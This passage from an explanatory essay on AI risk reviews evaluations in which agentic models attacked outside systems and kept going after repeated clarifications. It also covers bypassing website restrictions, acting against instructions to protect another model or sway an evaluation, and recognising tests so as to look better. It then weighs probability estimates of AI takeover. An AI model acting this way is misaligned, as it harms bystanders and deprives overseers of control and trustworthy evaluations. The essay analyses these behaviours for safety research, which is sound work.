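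Mythos 5 was the worst of the models, but six of the seven in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all Anthropic models, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

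### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the July attack was a fluke. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
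| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable successor might not hold back. The rate did rise as OpenAI's models became more capable, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 but then fell almost to zero.

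Anthropic's tests also show improvement. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July incident from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

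If these figures reflect how the models behave in ordinary use, they are strong evidence against the idea that more capable agents inevitably become more ruthless. But newer models are also much better at noticing tests. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. In another AISI test, an early version of Anthropic's later Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

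Awareness of being tested could in principle account for a fall as large as the one from about 80% to about 30% in Anthropic's recreated exercise. Suppose a model goes out of bounds in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured rate is 39.2%. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, the measured rate is 1.6%, even though its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is the same. The 2% and 96% figures come from different tests, so this calculation is not an estimate of what happened.

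Some independent evidence suggests real improvement. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of the training. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks its whole environment is fake may attack freely because it believes nobody is there. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do to real people. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of its task. Models also sometimes reason that they are in a simulation when they are doing real work, which happened in 0.76% of the internal traffic that OpenAI examined, so an agent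 that believes its victims are imaginary may be wrong.

Testers are trying to make their scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test of whether models sabotage safety research. Some versions also threaten the model with replacement. None of the models tested could reliably tell records of the test's scenarios from records of real use. If newer models did as well in tests like this as in less realistic ones, it would be much easier to believe that they had improved.

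### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation for some of these cases is that the agent misread its instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise, and the prompt hadn't specified which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Misreading probably explains most of the shutdown results too. Schneier calls unsanctioned conduct in these tests "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend. But misreading can't explain why Mythos 5 continued after 16 clarifications, when it could say that the attack was against the rules.

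Role-play explains the blackmail well, but it explains the other behaviour less well. An agent in a hacking exercise is in a sense playing a hacker, and such exercises often include invented people, which could be why Mythos 5 first took the maintainer for a "persona". But role-play doesn't explain why Claude bypassed restrictions on ordinary websites, where it had no fictional villain to play.

Over-persistence fits the most cases. If training rewards an agent for finishing and seldom rewards it for giving up, the agent may learn to treat every obstacle as part of the problem it has to solve. Anthropic is now removing or fixing training exercises that reward models for working around restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise suspect that training favoured models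 that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. The evidence for this is indirect. When Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and the bias did not increase during reinforcement learning.

Over-persistence is compatible with instrumental convergence, though it is sometimes offered as an innocent alternative explanation. Instrumental convergence concerns an agent's reasons to seek things like money and computing power, and persistence determines how far it acts on those reasons. Mythos 5 looked for money because it would not give up on an exercise. This was instrumental convergence on a very small scale, and the people it harmed or might have harmed were incidental to its goal.

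In the four serious incidents it found, Anthropic saw no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts for others as serious and found none. Reports of milder disobedience are more common. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that documented nearly 700 real-world cases and a fivefold rise between October 2025 and March 2026. People were also using many more agents by then, so the rise doesn't show that individual agents had become less obedient.

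Some models show signs of motives that no user supplied. In follow-up work on the blackmail experiments, Anthropic describes models that act against a user's instructions to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. This goes further beyond mere persistence than anything in the hacking incidents, though protecting another model is still far from wanting the world's resources.

An agent that built up money or computing power before any task required it, and kept doing so after the task was over, would be much stronger evidence for the indifference argument. ROME's mining looks a little like the first of these behaviours, but nobody has established what purpose, if any, the mining served.

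## How the premises combine into a probability

The indifference argument works only if all six premises are true. Suppose someone thinks each premise is 80% likely and that the premises are independent. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or 26%, so this person should expect at least one to be false, even though they think each is probably true. If each premise were 90% likely, the chance would be 53%, and at 50% it would be under 2%. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to large disagreements about the conclusion.

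### Carlsmith's calculation

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Its six premises differ from those of the indifference argument. For example, they do not require an intelligence explosion, and one concerns whether anyone would have a strong reason to build dangerous AI.

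| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
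| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every figure after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% in the fifth row, for example, is the chance that misaligned AI systems would disempower humanity if they had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. This lets Carlsmith multiply the figures without assuming that the premises are independent.

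He calls the estimate "highly-unstable". When he used low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies sell agents that plan over many steps and outperform experts at some kinds of research, and they compete hard to build better ones. If both premises were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to 9.9%. A proper revision would also reconsider the third and fourth premises, because people have learned a good deal since 2021 about how such agents behave.

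### Why a long chain can give too low a figure

Premises tend to be true or false together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six premises is 95% likely if it is hard and 65% likely if it is easy. Each premise is still 80% likely overall. But the chance that all six are true is 41%, instead of the 26% it would be if they were independent, because they all become likely at once if AI is hard to control.

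Conditional figures avoid this mistake in principle, but Carlsmith acknowledges that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone estimating his fifth premise has to picture a world in which developers deployed dangerous systems and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage, then judge how well that world would handle something worse. A person who pictures today's world instead will probably choose too low a figure.

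People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so an author can lower the final probability by adding steps. Someone who never goes above 80% gets at most 26% from six premises, and at most 7% from the same argument split into twelve. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that using few premises can hide how many separate things must be true. As a check, he reduced his own argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts the check removes much of the bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

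A chain of premises also describes only one route to disaster. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second premise. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the total chance of disaster would be about 14%. *We made a map of the Doom Debate* (2026), from an AI Safety Camp project led by Sean Herrington, sorts scenarios into branches that exclude one another. Each branch has a probability of happening and a probability of doom if it does, so a reader can multiply the two for each branch and add up the results.

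Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He objected to treating disaster as a series of steps that must all happen, when it might be more natural to list the many ways it could come about. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no disaster, which is a lot. This restatement is useful but doesn't show that the number is wrong, because people are rightly more than 95% confident that most specific stories about the future won't come true.

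### Why a vivid chain can give too high a figure

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. One group estimated the probability of a break for any reason, and another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break could also happen without an invasion. A step-by-step account of an AI takeover may persuade people in the same way, because each step makes the next easier to picture.

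Carlsmith has a similar worry. He says his scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He adds that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being concerned about it.

If Thorstad is right that the usual arguments don't show that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree, Carlsmith's third and fourth premises both lose much of their support, and both probabilities should be lower. Reducing them from 40% and 65% to 10% and 20%, for example, would lower Carlsmith's total from 5% to 0.4%. Links between premises can therefore make an estimate too high as well as too low.

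A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, also assessed Carlsmith's premises. They gave the last three 25%, 5% and 40%, and put the chance that all six were true at 1%. These answers are inconsistent, because the last three alone multiply to 0.5%, and adding more premises can't raise the total. Averages across a group don't have to multiply as one person's figures should, which may explain the gap. Critics of long chains would also predict this gap, because they expect people to give a higher figure when they judge the whole outcome directly. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%.

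### Asking what would have to go right

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
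- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The four safeguards are like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, and disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole in the same place. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first safeguard fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. It is about 66% if each safeguard's chance of working is 10%, and 0.01% if that chance is 90%.

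Cappelen and his co-authors consider the 90% view unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. Under their method, optimists have to explain where their optimism comes from. To keep the total at or below 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of a plateau must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if there isn't one.

Besides extinction, the estimates count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically for thousands of years or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. The long time frame also matters, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to only about 4% between now and 2070 but 63% over a thousand years, so oversight would have to be nearly perfect over the longer period.

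In a published reply, *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the three philosophers have not given good enough reasons to reject high confidence in alignment. The philosophers expect AI systems to promote some people's welfare over others' and so to come into conflict with people. Svarc points out that nation states do this too, and that showing states will destroy humanity would take a further argument. Svarc also shares Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence, and finds some of the philosophers' evidence about training rather mild. In one case, the supposed misalignment was a model asking the user a needless question before working out a sum.

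If someone gives alignment a 90% chance of working and leaves the other three safeguards at 50%, the chance of destruction falls from 6% to about 1%. Svarc's reply achieves its limited aim of showing that nobody has to accept a high estimate because of the arguments it criticises. It doesn't show that alignment will work, and Svarc acknowledges that more worrying evidence exists. Hacker-Opus, which attacked outside systems to get a better score, is a much more serious example than a needless question.

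In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung recommends using both methods. A list of steps to disaster gives a lower bound on the probability of disaster because it leaves out other routes there, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it leaves out other ways to survive. Dung's example of an omitted way to survive is a world in which many powerful AIs with bad goals stop one another from taking over. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

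These bounds hold only if the probabilities within each list are right. The upper bound also assumes that one survival story is enough to keep people safe, which Vredenburgh, another philosopher, disputes. AI that never became extremely powerful could still make economies, governments and armed forces more fragile as it spread through them, until some shock made them collapse together. Vredenburgh compares this to banks gradually running down their reserves before a financial crisis.

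### Extinction, takeover and timing

News reports often mix forecasts of extinction with forecasts of an AI takeover that some or all people might survive, and with forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, which would not by itself harm anyone.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He rated the risk from current models as low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts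 Over 10% Odds* reports. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing before the companies' stock-market listings. Coxon had already denied this, saying that senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press.

In an essay for the news site Zeteo that month, Soares wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. Unlike Hubinger's forecast, this one is conditional and has no deadline. The claim in Soares's book with Yudkowsky is conditional in the same way, and MIRI's figure of over 90% applies only if governments don't respond strongly.

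Christiano's forecasts are about takeover. In his November lectures, he said there was a "high risk" of takeover within three years, as Christiano and Wiblin record. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he did not equate takeover with extinction. His widely repeated "coin flip" estimate applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. He also said any number would be a subjective opinion. In September, he had estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

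Another figure from Christiano concerns what an AI could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is not a forecast of takeover, because an AI with that power might not use it.

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century,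 the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Some surveys combine outcomes in a single question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked other participants about the chance of the same outcome happening specifically because people could not control AI. The median answer was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The survey is good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but not that they had a precise probability in mind. It also predates most of the progress that alarmed Hubinger and Christiano.

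| Forecaster | Event | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Soares | Extinction | If anyone builds it with current techniques | Most likely outcome |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment amounting to catastrophe | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
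| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November | Takeover | If developers take the fastest path | About 50% |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |

Turning a takeover forecast into an extinction forecast requires the probability that a takeover would kill everyone, which Greenblatt guesses is 25%. Multiplying this by Christiano's September figure gives about a 4% chance of a takeover within three years that eventually leads to extinction. Multiplying it by the 5.4% in Carlsmith's fifth row gives 1.4%. Someone who agreed with Soares that an AI would almost certainly spare nobody would leave both figures nearly unchanged, at about 15% and 5%, so people who agree about the chance of a takeover can differ fourfold about the chance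 of extinction.
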